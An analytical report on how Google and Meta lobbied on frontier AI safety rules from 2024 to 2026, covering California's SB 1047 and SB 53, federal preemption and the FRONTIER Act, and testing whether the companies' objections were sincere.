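# Google's and Meta's lobbying on frontier AI regulation, 2024 to 2026

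## The claim and what would count as evidence for it

Between 2024 and 2026, lawmakers in California, Washington and Brussels worked on some of the first rules for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Google and Meta, which both build such models, lobbied in all three places. Critics now cite them as proof that technology companies' policy staff side with commercial interests when those interests conflict with safety rules.

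Part of that complaint is close to a truism, since lobbyists are paid to argue for their employer. The disputed part concerns motive and effect. Critics hold that the companies oppose rules that would make AI safer, and that they do so because the rules would cost them, not because of the technical and legal objections in their letters. If the companies accepted costly safety rules, that would count against this claim, as would objections that hold up no matter who makes them.

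### Who makes the claim

Teri Olle made one of the bluntest versions of the claim. Olle directs the advocacy group Economic Security California Action, which co-sponsored one of California's AI bills in 2024. "They simply won't put public interest above their profits," she said of the technology companies, according to Government Technology. State senator Scott Wiener, whose 2024 bill SB 1047 would have put safety duties and liability on developers of the costliest AI models, was more guarded. He described the big companies' opposition without giving a motive, telling a town hall that they "have not been cheerleading for this bill, to put it mildly," according to Transformer's *Wiener: SB 1047 is 'not looking to cover startups'*.

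Campaign groups tend to cite spending as evidence. Issue One, a political reform group, reviewed federal lobbying filings for the first three months of 2026 in *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026). Meta spent nearly $7.1 million and had 86 lobbyists, while Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent $4.1 million and had 88. The group also counted more than $190 million from the industry in super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates.

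These totals are weak evidence about frontier AI. The filings cover everything a company lobbies on, which for Meta includes privacy, competition, teen safety and liability for users' posts. Issue One's own argument is mostly about harm to children on social media. The totals also don't show whether a company lobbied for stricter or looser rules. Anthropic, a rival AI developer, spent nearly $1.6 million in the same quarter, more than four times what it spent a year earlier. Yet Anthropic wants a new federal agency with the power to block a model's release, according to *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of five developers' policy statements.

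The Tech Oversight Project's *$653 million in Campaign Contributions, Armies of Lobbyists* (2026) makes a charge that is easier to check. Citing the consumer group Public Citizen, it lists Google and Meta among the companies pushing for "blanket AI preemption". Federal preemption means a national law or order that overrides or blocks state laws on the same subject. A company's own submissions can show whether it asked for preemption and what it offered in place of the state laws.

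### The companies' reply

Neither company says it opposes regulation. In *7 principles for getting AI regulation right*, published in June 2024 while SB 1047 was pending, Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, wrote that "AI is too important not to regulate, and too important not to regulate well." He pointed to five bills in Congress as the better approach.

Two years later, Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) proposed the company's own design, a frontier AI regulatory organization, or FARO, modeled on the body that polices American stockbrokers. The industry would pay for it, a federal agency would supervise it, and its board would mix independent directors with company representatives. Every developer of a frontier model would join. Before releasing a materially new model, a developer would attest that it had followed its own published safety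 framework and applied appropriate standards for testing. Once a year, outside auditors would check the developer, at first only on whether it had kept to that framework, and would send their final reports to the FARO in confidence. Audits against common technical standards would begin once such standards exist. Walker's summary, *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance* (2026), calls the audits "voluntary".

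Critics read the plan as more lobbying. Gondwe (2026) makes this case in the title of an essay, *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm*. In a podcast interview, *Google's Kent Walker on Regulating Frontier AI* (2026), the law lecturer Kevin Frazier asked Walker whether big tech was building a "regulatory moat", meaning rules that protect established companies. Walker called such questions the right ones and said the design should draw on earlier bodies of this kind, including how they chose their boards. He then argued that standards have to move as fast as the technology, which requires people who work at its cutting edge. This is a fair reason to use expert staff, but it doesn't explain how to stop the experts' employers from writing rules to suit themselves.

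Meta's idea of sound regulation is much less substantial. Its page about political engagement says it wants "smart regulation" and that "pro-innovation regulation matters". Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, went further in a 2026 essay, *The Future Is for Everyone*. As Pielemeier and colleagues summarize it, he rejects government review before release, arguing that even a month's delay could end the United States' lead. He proposes that companies lend the government partly trained models and technical staff during training. The essay does not mention outside audits.

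Both companies also defend lobbying as ordinary participation in politics. Google says it wants a voice in the political process, and Meta says it backs candidates whose positions fit its "public policy views and business interests". Neither company denies acting on its interests, but both deny that those interests conflict with safety, so critics have to prove that they do.

### What a policy arm does and whom it answers to

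A company's policy team meets legislators and their staff, comments on draft rules, proposes wording, writes letters for or against bills and helps decide where political donations go. According to Google's *Transparency* page, its team's job is to explain products to officials and "advocate for policies that promote innovation and the growth of the web". Karan Bhatia heads the team and works directly with Walker, who reports to the chief executive. A committee of independent directors reviews the company's lobbying every year.

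At Meta the central figure is Joel Kaplan, the chief global affairs officer and a former deputy chief of staff in George W. Bush's White House. Allen (2026), in *Joel Kaplan leaving Meta after 15 years as policy chief*, credits him with protecting the company's personalized-advertising business from regulators around the world. Kaplan will leave in 2027. Part of his work goes to Dina Powell McCormick, Meta's president, who also co-heads its program to build AI infrastructure. She will soon be responsible for both the data centers and relations with the governments that regulate what runs in them. Brian Rice, a former aide to John Kerry, became head of US government affairs earlier in 2026. Rob Sherman, a policy vice president and deputy chief privacy officer, and Greg Maurer, a vice president of public policy, also appear repeatedly in the record.

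Safety researchers, by contrast, test models for dangerous abilities, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and design safeguards against them. The work of the two groups sometimes overlaps. Google's white paper draws on the Frontier Safety Framework of Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, which sets out how the lab identifies and responds to severe risks. But a company can employ excellent safety researchers and still lobby against a safety bill, so the quality of its research doesn't show how it lobbies.

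Companies also lobby through trade associations that they fund. Google and Meta were both members of TechNet, which opposed SB 1047, The Nation (2024) reported. Walker sits on TechNet's executive council, according to its online profile *Kent Walker*. Google and Meta both say that membership does not mean they endorse everything an association does. The disclaimer is convenient for them, but it has some merit, because Anthropic and OpenAI also belonged to TechNet and want quite different things from Google and from each other. A letter that a company signs itself is much better evidence of its position than a letter from its association.

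### What each company had at stake

In 2024 Meta released its best models, the Llama series, as open-weight models, which anyone could download, run and modify. A company that keeps a model on its own servers can watch for misuse and cut off a user, but it can do neither once the model's trained parameters are public. The AI Alliance, a coalition that includes Meta and IBM, objected mainly that SB 1047 would make developers partly responsible for what strangers built from a downloaded model. Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* describes the open letter in which the coalition made this objection. Such a rule burdens Meta more than a company that only sells access to its models.

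Meta's position has since changed. In April 2026 it launched a model named Muse Spark and kept it closed, which Bloomberg Government described as a departure from its earlier strategy in *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026). In August Zuckerberg released a new open-weight model and asked for lower US barriers to such models, according to Reuters' *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026). On October 12 Meta released the Muse Wonder series, which it called its most capable models in *Muse Wonder* (2026). Customers can use them through a paid subscription or a programming interface. Meta would not say whether it will ever publish their parameters, though its AI chief, Alexandr Wang, said, "We're still committed to open source," as Fried (2026) reported in *Meta unveils new frontier-class AI models to compete with OpenAI, Anthropic*.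 Three days later the company published the parameters of a different model, announced in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026).

As of early December 2026, Meta still gives models away, but not its strongest ones. Openness therefore explains its 2024 letters better than its current statements about frontier models, where it has a product to sell, much as Google does.

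Google keeps its main Gemini models closed and sells access to them, in part through its cloud business, so liability for downloaded models matters less to it and anything that delays or blocks a release matters more. *Senate's Proposed AI Kill Switch Could Give Washington Veto Power* (Ehsan, 2026), an article for investors, links a Senate proposal of that kind to Google's $460 billion backlog of cloud business that is under contract but not yet delivered. That figure is at best an upper limit on the business such a rule could affect, because a cloud backlog also includes ordinary storage and computing, which a rule on model releases would not affect.

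Google's and Meta's size makes their commercial interest in regulation harder to judge, because a rule that is expensive to follow can help companies that can afford it. Fei-Fei Li, who co-directs Stanford's institute for human-centered AI, warned that SB 1047 could concentrate the technology in a few big companies. If she was right, the bill had some commercial benefit for Google and Meta, but Local News Matters reported that both wrote to lawmakers opposing it.

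### Three explanations and four tests

A company may oppose a safety rule out of commercial interest. If that is its main reason, it should object most to the rules that would cost it most. We would expect Meta to fight hardest over liability for open models and Google over delays to release, and either might support a rule that exempts its own products. Companies can also pursue their interests by helping to draft rules. In *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026), McQue reported that tech companies were trying to word state chatbot rules to exempt some of their key products.

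A company may also sincerely think a rule is badly designed. Several laws, for example, cover only models trained with more than a set amount of computation, often 10^26 operations. Google's white paper objects that such a threshold covers some harmless models and misses some dangerous ones, and Walker points out that smaller models keep getting more capable. Someone with no financial stake in Google could make the same argument. Google would accept the threshold as a stopgap until there is a test based on what a model can do.

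Or the company may want one national rule in place of fifty. In 2024 TechNet and other associations argued that Washington was already dealing with AI safety and that states should wait. Wiener himself told Obsolete, in *The Tech Industry is the Biggest Blocker to Meaningful AI Safety Regulations*, that he would prefer "one strong federal law" but did not expect one soon, since Congress had barely regulated technology in decades. If no national rule is coming, asking states to wait for one has the same effect as asking for no rule. Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Girds for New Battle to Block State AI Rules* (2025) reported that by August 2025 Google, Meta and OpenAI were pressing the White House and Congress to block state AI rules, which is different from asking for a federal rule.

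All three explanations can be true of the same letter. Nobody outside the companies can observe their motives directly, but applying four tests to the public record helps to tell the explanations apart.

One test is whether the company offered a workable alternative. The proposal has to say which models it covers, what developers must do, who checks compliance and what happens after a breach, and it must have had a realistic chance of passing in some legislature at the time. People who sincerely dislike a regulation's design usually have a better one in mind. A company can easily pass this test with a weak proposal, so it also matters whether the alternative would have required the company to do anything it was not already doing.

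Another kind of evidence is whether the company changed its position when lawmakers met its objections. If a company names a fault in a bill, lawmakers remove it and the opposition softens, the fault was probably a real reason. If the company replaces resolved objections with new ones, that suggests it was not. Checking this requires dated letters from before and after an amendment, and a judgment of how much the amendment fixed. A company that thinks states should not regulate frontier AI at all will keep opposing a bill however good the draft becomes.

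Judging that last case requires knowing whether the company accepted similar duties elsewhere. If it rejects a duty to publish a safety framework in a state bill but backs the same duty in a federal bill, or signs the EU's voluntary code of practice for AI developers, then it objected to the state making the rule, and its preference for a national rule looks sincere. If it rejects the duty everywhere, that explanation fails. Acceptance is weaker evidence where the law already binds the company, because signing then adds little to what it must already do.

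The remaining test is whether experts who take no money from the company or its trade associations made the same specific objection. Such experts are hard to find. Li's institute at Stanford, for example, receives funding from Google and IBM, so her agreement is weak evidence here, though that does not make her wrong. Independent agreement cannot show why a company objected, but it does bear on the critics' assumption that the rule would have made AI safer. If independent experts thought it would not, opposing the rule was not a choice of profit over safety, whatever the company's reasons were.

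## Letters to lawmakers: California's SB 1047 and SB 53

SB 1047 provides the most detailed view of how Google and Meta respond to a safety bill. Both companies wrote under their own names to California lawmakers, who kept amending the bill as objections came in, so readers can compare the companies' objections with the amendments.

### What SB 1047 required

Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It applied to a newly trained AI model only if the training took more than 10^26 computing operations and cost more than $100 million. In a June analysis, staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) estimated that the most advanced models of the day had used about a tenth of that computing power. A company that retrained someone else's covered model would become responsible for the result only if the retraining used at least 3 × 10^25 operations. Otherwise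 the original developer stayed responsible, which matters for Meta's case.

Under the June version, a developer had to write a safety and security protocol before training a model. The protocol had to give "reasonable assurance" that the model would not create an unreasonable risk of "critical harm" and name the tests that would support that conclusion. Critical harm included mass casualties from a biological weapon and a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage. The developer also had to be able to shut down training and every copy of the model under its control. After training, it had to assess the model and add safeguards, and it could not release the model if it still posed an unreasonable risk. From 2028, an outside auditor would have to certify that the developer had complied.

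The state attorney general would enforce these duties. A first violation could cost a developer up to 10 percent of what it spent building the model, excluding labor, and later violations up to 30 percent. Private citizens would have no right to sue, according to GovTech's *Some in Industry Push Back Against California's AI Regulations*.

Employees who reported a dangerous model or a breach of the rules to the state got new protection. Existing law mainly protects people who report illegal conduct, as The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* explained, but much of what worries AI workers is legal.

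The Senate passed the bill 32 to 1 in May 2024. Meta's letter followed in June.

### Meta's objections

Rob Sherman, Meta's policy vice president, wrote the five-page letter to Wiener. He said that Meta shared the senator's goals but that the bill would not achieve them, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. He objected that there was no agreed way to test for safety, that the bill put too heavy a burden on open-source providers, and that it would hurt small firms.

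On testing, Sherman accused Wiener of "creating a mandate to meet standards that don't exist". But the bill set no benchmark for a model to pass. Developers would choose their own tests and explain why those tests were good enough, though they could not know in advance whether a court would accept their choice. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill*, which mostly rebuts the bill's critics, concedes that it is hard to find out everything a frontier model can do and that the industry is still working out how.

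Wiener answered that he was only asking large labs for "the safety testing that they have publicly committed to doing". He had a point, particularly about Google. Anthropic's letter on the bill described the required protocols as similar in spirit to the frameworks that several developers, including Google DeepMind, had adopted voluntarily. Sixteen companies had promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish such frameworks. A company can reasonably run tests by choice and still object to being liable for running them badly, but agreed benchmarks would not remove that objection.

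Sherman's complaint about open models was stronger. He wrote of "unrealistic obligations on open source providers", and the public argument on this subject treated two different duties as one.

SB 1047 initially required developers to be able to shut a model down. Developers cannot shut down copies that others have downloaded, so an unlimited duty would have made publishing a model very risky. MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* describes how Wiener narrowed the duty in early June by excluding models released under certain kinds of license. The California Chamber of Commerce complained that the new wording was hard to interpret. The Assembly committee then resolved the problem, two months before the August amendments, by limiting the duty to copies the developer controlled.

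The other duty was to answer for modified copies. The committee's staff supported the bill and called its requirements "not onerous", but they had doubts about this one. The original developer would be responsible for any version that someone else had retrained with up to 3 × 10^25 operations, nearly a third of the computing power that made a model "covered". According to leaked figures, OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on about 13 trillion tokens, the word fragments that such models process. OpenAI said that a model's behavior starts to change after retraining on 50 to 100 examples, which the staff put at roughly 200,000 tokens, about 65 million times less text. Someone could strip out a model's safeguards with a tiny amount of retraining, and the original developer would still have to vouch for the result. "It is not clear that this is possible," the staff wrote. Their remedy was to let a new state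 agency adjust the threshold from 2027.

Wiener publicly replied to Meta the same day as the letter, saying that the bill "doesn't ban open sourcing". This is true but doesn't address the point about modified copies. He also told the San Francisco Chronicle that he had already clarified how much someone else must change a model before its original developer stops being liable. The staff worried that this threshold had been set too high.

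The complaint that SB 1047 would hurt small firms depends on the complaint that it would discourage open models. Wiener replied, "It doesn't cover startups," and given the $100 million threshold he was almost certainly right. Meta argued that the bill would hurt startups indirectly, because they build products on free models such as Llama and would lose out if liability discouraged Meta from publishing them. *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry* (Lovely, 2024) quotes Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, as writing, "Meta will be fine, but AI start-ups will just die." LeCun was a researcher, so hostility to SB 1047 extended beyond Meta's policy arm. The argument has since weakened, because Meta stopped publishing its strongest models in 2026 even though SB 1047 never became law.

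### Google's letter

Google told lawmakers that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions for AI development and deployment", according to The Markup, which describes the letters from Google, Meta and Microsoft as lengthy. In the quoted line, Google forecasts the effect on the business climate but does not identify a provision that Wiener could have fixed, so its case is harder to assess than Meta's on the public evidence.

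The forecast is doubtful for development. The bill covered any company doing business in California, wherever it trained its models, so a company that moved its engineers to Texas would still have been covered unless it also gave up its Californian customers. Wiener recalled that technology companies had predicted an exodus over the state's 2018 privacy law, and that it never came. Google's forecast was more plausible for deployment, because companies do sometimes withhold products from strict jurisdictions, even large ones. Representative Zoe Lofgren, a Democrat whose district covers much of Silicon Valley, pointed out in a letter published by House Science Committee Democrats that Meta had recently held back advanced models from Europe because of the rules there.

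Both companies said little about the whistleblower protections. Google declined to comment on them when The Markup asked, and Meta would not make Kevin McKinley, its state policy manager, available. This reveals little about their positions, since they may have disliked the protections and thought it unwise to say so, or they may have had no objection.

### The August amendments

On August 15 the Assembly Appropriations Committee passed the bill with substantial changes. Wiener removed the penalty for perjury, changed the legal standard for developers' safety duties and gave up the proposed Frontier Model Division, according to the Los Angeles Times' *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024). The earlier version would have let the state punish a company for breaking the safety rules even if nothing had gone wrong, but the amended bill would hold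 a company liable only if its technology caused real harm or an imminent danger, according to the news story *California A.I. Bill Is Amended; Vote Is Expected by End of August*.

The amendments only partly resolved Meta's concerns. Meta would no longer be penalized just for publishing a model that somebody might misuse, but it might still be held responsible if an outsider retrained one of its models and caused a catastrophe with it. The amendments also did not supply the missing benchmarks, though the looser standard made their absence less risky for developers.

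The amendments did not change either company's position, and Meta declined to discuss them with the Los Angeles Times. When the bill cleared the legislature at the end of August, Meta issued an unsigned statement calling it "well intended but not ready to become law", CalMatters (2024) reported. The statement again mentioned the state's open-source tradition. Google still opposed the bill when the Assembly voted, according to ABC News' *California advances landmark legislation to regulate large AI models*, and opponents were by then arguing that the federal government should set the rules.

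A week before the amendments, McKinley told the newspaper's editorial board that he had not proposed changes because SB 1047 was "actually a really hard bill to red line and fix". But Anthropic had proposed changes in a letter of July 23, asking lawmakers to drop the new agency and to hold companies responsible for catastrophes instead of policing them beforehand. After the amendments, Anthropic (2024) told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill was now "halfway between our suggested version and the original" and that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. In *SB 1047 Final Takes and Also AB 3211*, a supporter of the bill went through Anthropic's requests and thought the company was underselling its success and had got at least three quarters of what it wanted.

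The comparison with Anthropic is damaging to Meta, but less than it first appears. Anthropic sells access to closed models and asked for changes that suited that business. Nobody had solved Meta's problem with modified copies, so its continued opposition does not prove that the problem was a pretext. But Meta apparently didn't try to solve it, even though the staff analysis came close to inviting a proposal for a lower retraining threshold. A company worried mainly about that clause had good reason to send one. Meta's letters show only the arguments it was willing to defend in public. Wiener said he had met its representatives, and they may have been either more or less constructive in private.

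### Who agreed with them

Many people outside the two companies disliked SB 1047, though most of them had ties to the industry. Fei-Fei Li wrote in *Fortune* that its "kill switch" would "devastate the open-source community". By then the bill no longer required developers to be able to shut down downloaded copies of their models, so her objection was out of date. Lovely noted that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the bill's most aggressive opponent, had recently invested in Li's startup. Li had also been chief AI scientist at Google Cloud.

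Lofgren argued that the science of AI safety was too young for such a law. According to Lovely, she has taken hundreds of thousands of dollars from technology and venture capital donors, and her daughter works on Google's legal team. On August 15, Lofgren and seven other Democratic members of Congress from California asked Newsom to veto the bill. A further letter, also published by House Science Committee Democrats, argued that if California restricted the release of a dangerous modified model, someone could publish it in another state and Californians could still download it.

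The worry about open models had the widest support. Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024) told Wiener that the bill needed work to avoid harming open-source developers. All three publish or host open software, so they had their own interests, but they were not defending Meta's. Russell Wald, deputy director of Li's institute at Stanford, said after the August amendments that they did "little to address real concerns from academic institutions and open-source communities". These concerns, and those of the committee staff, who were on the other side of the argument, make it hard to dismiss Meta's point about modified copies as an invention of its lobbyists.

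Experts disagreed about whether the bill would have made AI safer. Two of the field's most prominent scientists, Yoshua Bengio and former Google researcher Geoffrey Hinton, endorsed it. They and two co-signatories wrote that the risks were "probable and significant enough to make safety testing and common-sense precautions necessary". On September 9, at least 113 current and former employees of AI companies, including Google DeepMind and Meta, signed a letter asking Newsom to approve the bill, according to the encyclopedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. The signatories came from five companies and were a small sample of the people who work there, but the letter shows that some current or former technical staff at Google and Meta disagreed with the policy staff.

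### The trade associations

The register of opponents that the Assembly committee published in June lists Google's and Meta's associations but not the companies themselves. These associations include TechNet and the Chamber of Progress, which represents Google, Meta and Amazon, according to The Verge. The California Chamber of Commerce led the largest coalition.

These letters contain some good arguments. The early bill let a developer escape most duties by certifying, before training a model, that it would have no hazardous capabilities. Chamber of Progress (2024) called this effectively impossible, and the Chamber of Commerce called it a "perpetual catch-22". The Assembly committee agreed and deleted the exemption in June. The associations' objection therefore led to a stricter bill, since the exemption could only have reduced the number of models under the law. They continued to oppose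 the bill.

The Chamber of Progress also argued that SB 1047 would entrench the largest AI developers. Entrenchment would serve the commercial interests of the association's biggest backers, so it probably chose this argument to appeal to legislators who distrust those backers rather than because it believed it.

By August the coalition had stopped claiming that amendments would help. The California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024) called the bill "fundamentally flawed," said redrafting could not save it, and called for a national approach instead. In R Street's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* (2024), a separate coalition that included the Chamber of Progress acknowledged that supporters had made several changes in good faith, but still objected to the bill regulating the development of models at all. This position is principled, but it also means that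 resolving the earlier objections about wording would not have settled the matter.

Some of the associations' claims were wrong. In September the California Chamber of Commerce (2024) urged a veto partly on the grounds that the bill demanded "unrealistic guarantees", but even the stricter text from before August stated that reasonable assurance "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty".

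### The veto

Newsom (2024) vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, mainly because it selected models for regulation by their cost and computing power. He wrote that smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous and that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill ignored whether a model was being used in a high-risk setting, an argument the Chamber of Commerce's coalition had made in June.

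When he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom did not repeat Meta's complaints about open models or small firms, and he rejected the idea that California should leave regulation to Washington. A state-only approach "may well be warranted", he wrote, especially if Congress did nothing. A Google spokesperson thanked him for the veto. The lobbying may well have influenced him, since a governor would notice opposition from the state's largest industry, but his stated reasons overlap too loosely with the industry's case to prove it.

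### SB 53

Newsom appointed a group of experts to work out a better approach, and it reported in June 2025. Wiener turned its recommendations into SB 53. The new bill kept the threshold of 10^26 operations, whistleblower protection, a duty to report serious incidents, and the written safety protocol, which developers now had to publish. It dropped the ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk, the requirement to be able to shut a model down, and the new state board. Developers would have to describe how they handle catastrophic risks, but the bill set no standard for doing so, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). In the final version, the maximum penalty for a violation was $1 million (California Legislature analysis), a trivial sum for a company of Google's or Meta's size.

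SB 53 left out nearly everything that Sherman had complained about. It set no testing standard for developers to meet and did not require them to vouch for changes that others made to their models. In July the Assembly committee also proposed exempting developers with less than $100 million in annual revenue, to protect startups. If the objections raised in 2024 were the real reasons for opposing SB 1047, there should have been less opposition to SB 53.

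The Chamber of Commerce and its technology allies moved from outright opposition to "oppose unless amended" on SB 53, and TechNet still held that position in September. The committee cautioned in its final analysis that some groups might not have had time to respond to the latest changes. The Chamber of Progress, however, opposed SB 53 outright in July, when the bill required little of developers beyond disclosure. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that it had objected to SB 1047 because of that bill's particular defects.

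None of this establishes where Google and Meta themselves stood, since an association's position can be a compromise or the preference of its most determined member. In a California State Senate press release, Wiener's office described SB 53 as writing into law the voluntary commitments that Meta, Google and others had already made. By that account, supporting the bill would have required little new from either company, and opposing it would have meant resisting a legal duty to do what the company had already promised.

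In August 2025, while SB 53 was still before the legislature, Meta announced a super PAC for California's state elections. Newsom signed the bill that September.

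## Policy submissions and signatures: federal preemption and the EU AI Act

In March 2025, six months before Newsom signed SB 53, Google asked the White House to stop states from passing laws of that kind. It was responding to the Trump administration's request for comments on a national AI Action Plan, which Meta also answered that month. The companies could use these comments to describe the rules they wanted, whereas their letters to California had responded to a bill someone else had written.

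### What they asked the White House for

In its *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology* (2025), Google asked the administration to support "federal preemption of state-level laws that affect frontier AI models". It suggested that the Commerce Department instead create voluntary tests for major AI risks, write security guidelines and help develop a market of private evaluators. Google also wanted the federal government to build up its own ability to judge whether a model could help with biological weapons or cyberattacks.

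The federal government has weapons expertise that no state can match. That is a good reason to have it do the testing, but not a reason to make the tests voluntary. Google's proposal would not have obliged any developer to test a model or publish a safety framework.

Google also argued that developers should not "bear responsibility for misuse by customers or end users", because developers often cannot see how a customer uses a model. That argument applies better to Meta's downloadable models than to Google's own, which run on servers Google controls.

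Meta shared its submission with the technology newsletter Platformer. According to Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan*, Meta devoted most of the submission to defending open models. It warned that export controls on them would let Chinese companies such as DeepSeek set the world's standard. It also asked Trump to declare by executive order that training on copyrighted data is fair use.

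Two accounts differ slightly on what Meta wanted done about state AI laws. PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want* says Meta warned that fragmented state rules would raise costs and stifle innovation. RightsTech's *Emboldened by Trump, A.I. Companies Lobby for Fewer Rules* (2025), which reposts a news summary, lists Meta with Google and OpenAI among companies that had asked the Trump administration to block state AI laws. Neither account mentions Meta offering to accept a federal safety duty in exchange.

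Platformer also noted that the word "safety" appeared once in Google's submission and never in Meta's. This is weak evidence that the companies were indifferent to safety, because Vice President JD Vance had just dismissed "hand-wringing about safety" in a speech, and even Anthropic used the word only in the name of a government institute. Google did discuss biological and cyber risks, but as matters of national security, which was the language its readers preferred. Its complaint that policymakers had paid "disproportionate attention to the risks" is stronger evidence, because Google didn't need to include it for its submission to be considered.

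### From the moratorium to the executive order

Congress soon considered a much blunter measure than Google had requested. A budget bill included a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, with no federal safety rules to replace them. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium on July 1, 2025 (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026).

A company that endorsed the moratorium would have been asking for no rule at all, at least temporarily. There is little public record of what Google and Meta themselves said about it. In August, seven weeks after the vote, the press reported that they were pressing the White House and Congress to block state rules. These reports suggest that the lopsided defeat did not change the companies' aim, but they do not establish what either would have accepted in return.

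Kaplan made Meta's case publicly that autumn in Axios' *Inside the AI race*, a sponsored interview. He said that states had introduced "something like 1100 pieces of legislation" in 2025 and that the resulting patchwork would be hard to comply with. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade association whose members include Google and Meta, counted 1,134 bills, of which states had enacted 131, or about one in nine.

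Even 131 is far too high a count for frontier AI, because state AI laws also cover subjects such as deepfakes and hiring. When members of Congress later drafted a federal replacement for state frontier safety laws, they named three, from California, New York and Illinois. Three laws can still conflict with one another, and more may follow. But when a company complains about 1,100 bills, most of those bills concern subjects other than frontier AI.

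In November 2025, CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated that preempting the patchwork of state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Some $561 billion of this was extra tax revenue expected from faster adoption of AI, and Broadband Breakfast points out that the figure depends on CCIA's own assumptions. The estimate is of little use for judging what it costs Google or Meta to comply with a frontier safety law.

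The same month, the administration and technology lobbyists tried to attach preemption to the annual defense bill, which Congress reliably passes. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, and House Majority Leader Steve Scalise led the effort, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Seeks to Halt State AI Rules Vilified by Tech Industry* (2025). On December 11 Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and withheld some federal broadband money from states whose laws the administration considered "onerous". Like the moratorium, the order put pressure on state laws but imposed no safety duties on developers.

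In a March 2026 framework, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, said the framework underscored the urgency of American leadership in AI, and warned that an overly restrictive approach might invite legal challenges. Meanwhile, CCIA was opposing individual state bills. In May it asked Connecticut Governor Ned Lamont to veto a broad AI bill, but he signed it. CCIA would probably have opposed such bills whether it sincerely wanted one national law or wanted no law at all.

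### A bill that offered both halves of the bargain

The best opportunity to distinguish those two wishes came on June 4, 2026, when Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act. The draft would block state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years but leave states free to regulate how people use them, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

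In return, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including risks from models they used only internally. They could face penalties of up to $1 million a day. Samp, Tobey and colleagues (2026) explained in *US Federal* that the draft also required outside audits. The audits and the freeze on state laws would expire together after three years unless Congress renewed them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*.

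A company that wanted a single national rule had good reason to support this package, even if it disagreed with the details. Supporting only the freeze would suggest that it wanted no rule. Neither Google nor Meta is known to have commented publicly on the draft. *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026), from Jay Obernolte's office, quotes only lawmakers. Either company may have commented privately, since the sponsors had asked for feedback. Companies often say nothing publicly about early drafts, so this silence shouldn't count heavily against them.

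Most safety advocates who spoke up opposed the freeze. Brad Carson, a former congressman who runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake" because it would stop states from responding to new harms. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, judged the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but thought the bill would do more harm than good as written because its preemption was so broad.

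The sponsors responded to this criticism on July 23 by introducing a revised version, the FRONTIER Act, which covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office, the bill would stop states from imposing new duties on developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. Bullock now called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction".

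Lori Trahan's office's *What They're Saying* collected this and other praise from research and advocacy groups, but it includes nothing from Google, Meta or CCIA. TechNet, the association that had lobbied against SB 1047, said in a statement on the new bill that America needs a federal framework for evaluating national security risks, and called the June draft "a constructive starting point". That is friendlier than its attitude to California's bills, but it doesn't establish what Google or Meta would accept.

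Google's own plan for an industry-funded regulator, the FARO, is a better indication. Both that plan and the FRONTIER Act would have outside auditors check every year that large developers follow their own safety frameworks. Google's plan would keep the audit report confidential, but the Act would make developers publish it with sensitive parts removed.

The bill also sets stricter rules for companies that have more than $5 billion in revenue and have spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years. Google and Meta almost certainly qualify. Each would have to hire a licensed verifier to judge both whether it had kept its own promises and whether its safeguards were good enough. The verifier could see unredacted records at any time. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to alert the secretary of commerce within 72 hours, and the secretary could suspend the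 model.

Google's plan would postpone that kind of judgment until common standards exist. Even so, Google's position had changed considerably since March 2025, when it requested voluntary tests. Meta's stated position is much harder to reconcile with the bill, because Zuckerberg had objected to delaying a release by even a month, and a provisional suspension under the FRONTIER Act could last 45 days.

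### The midterms and the federal floor

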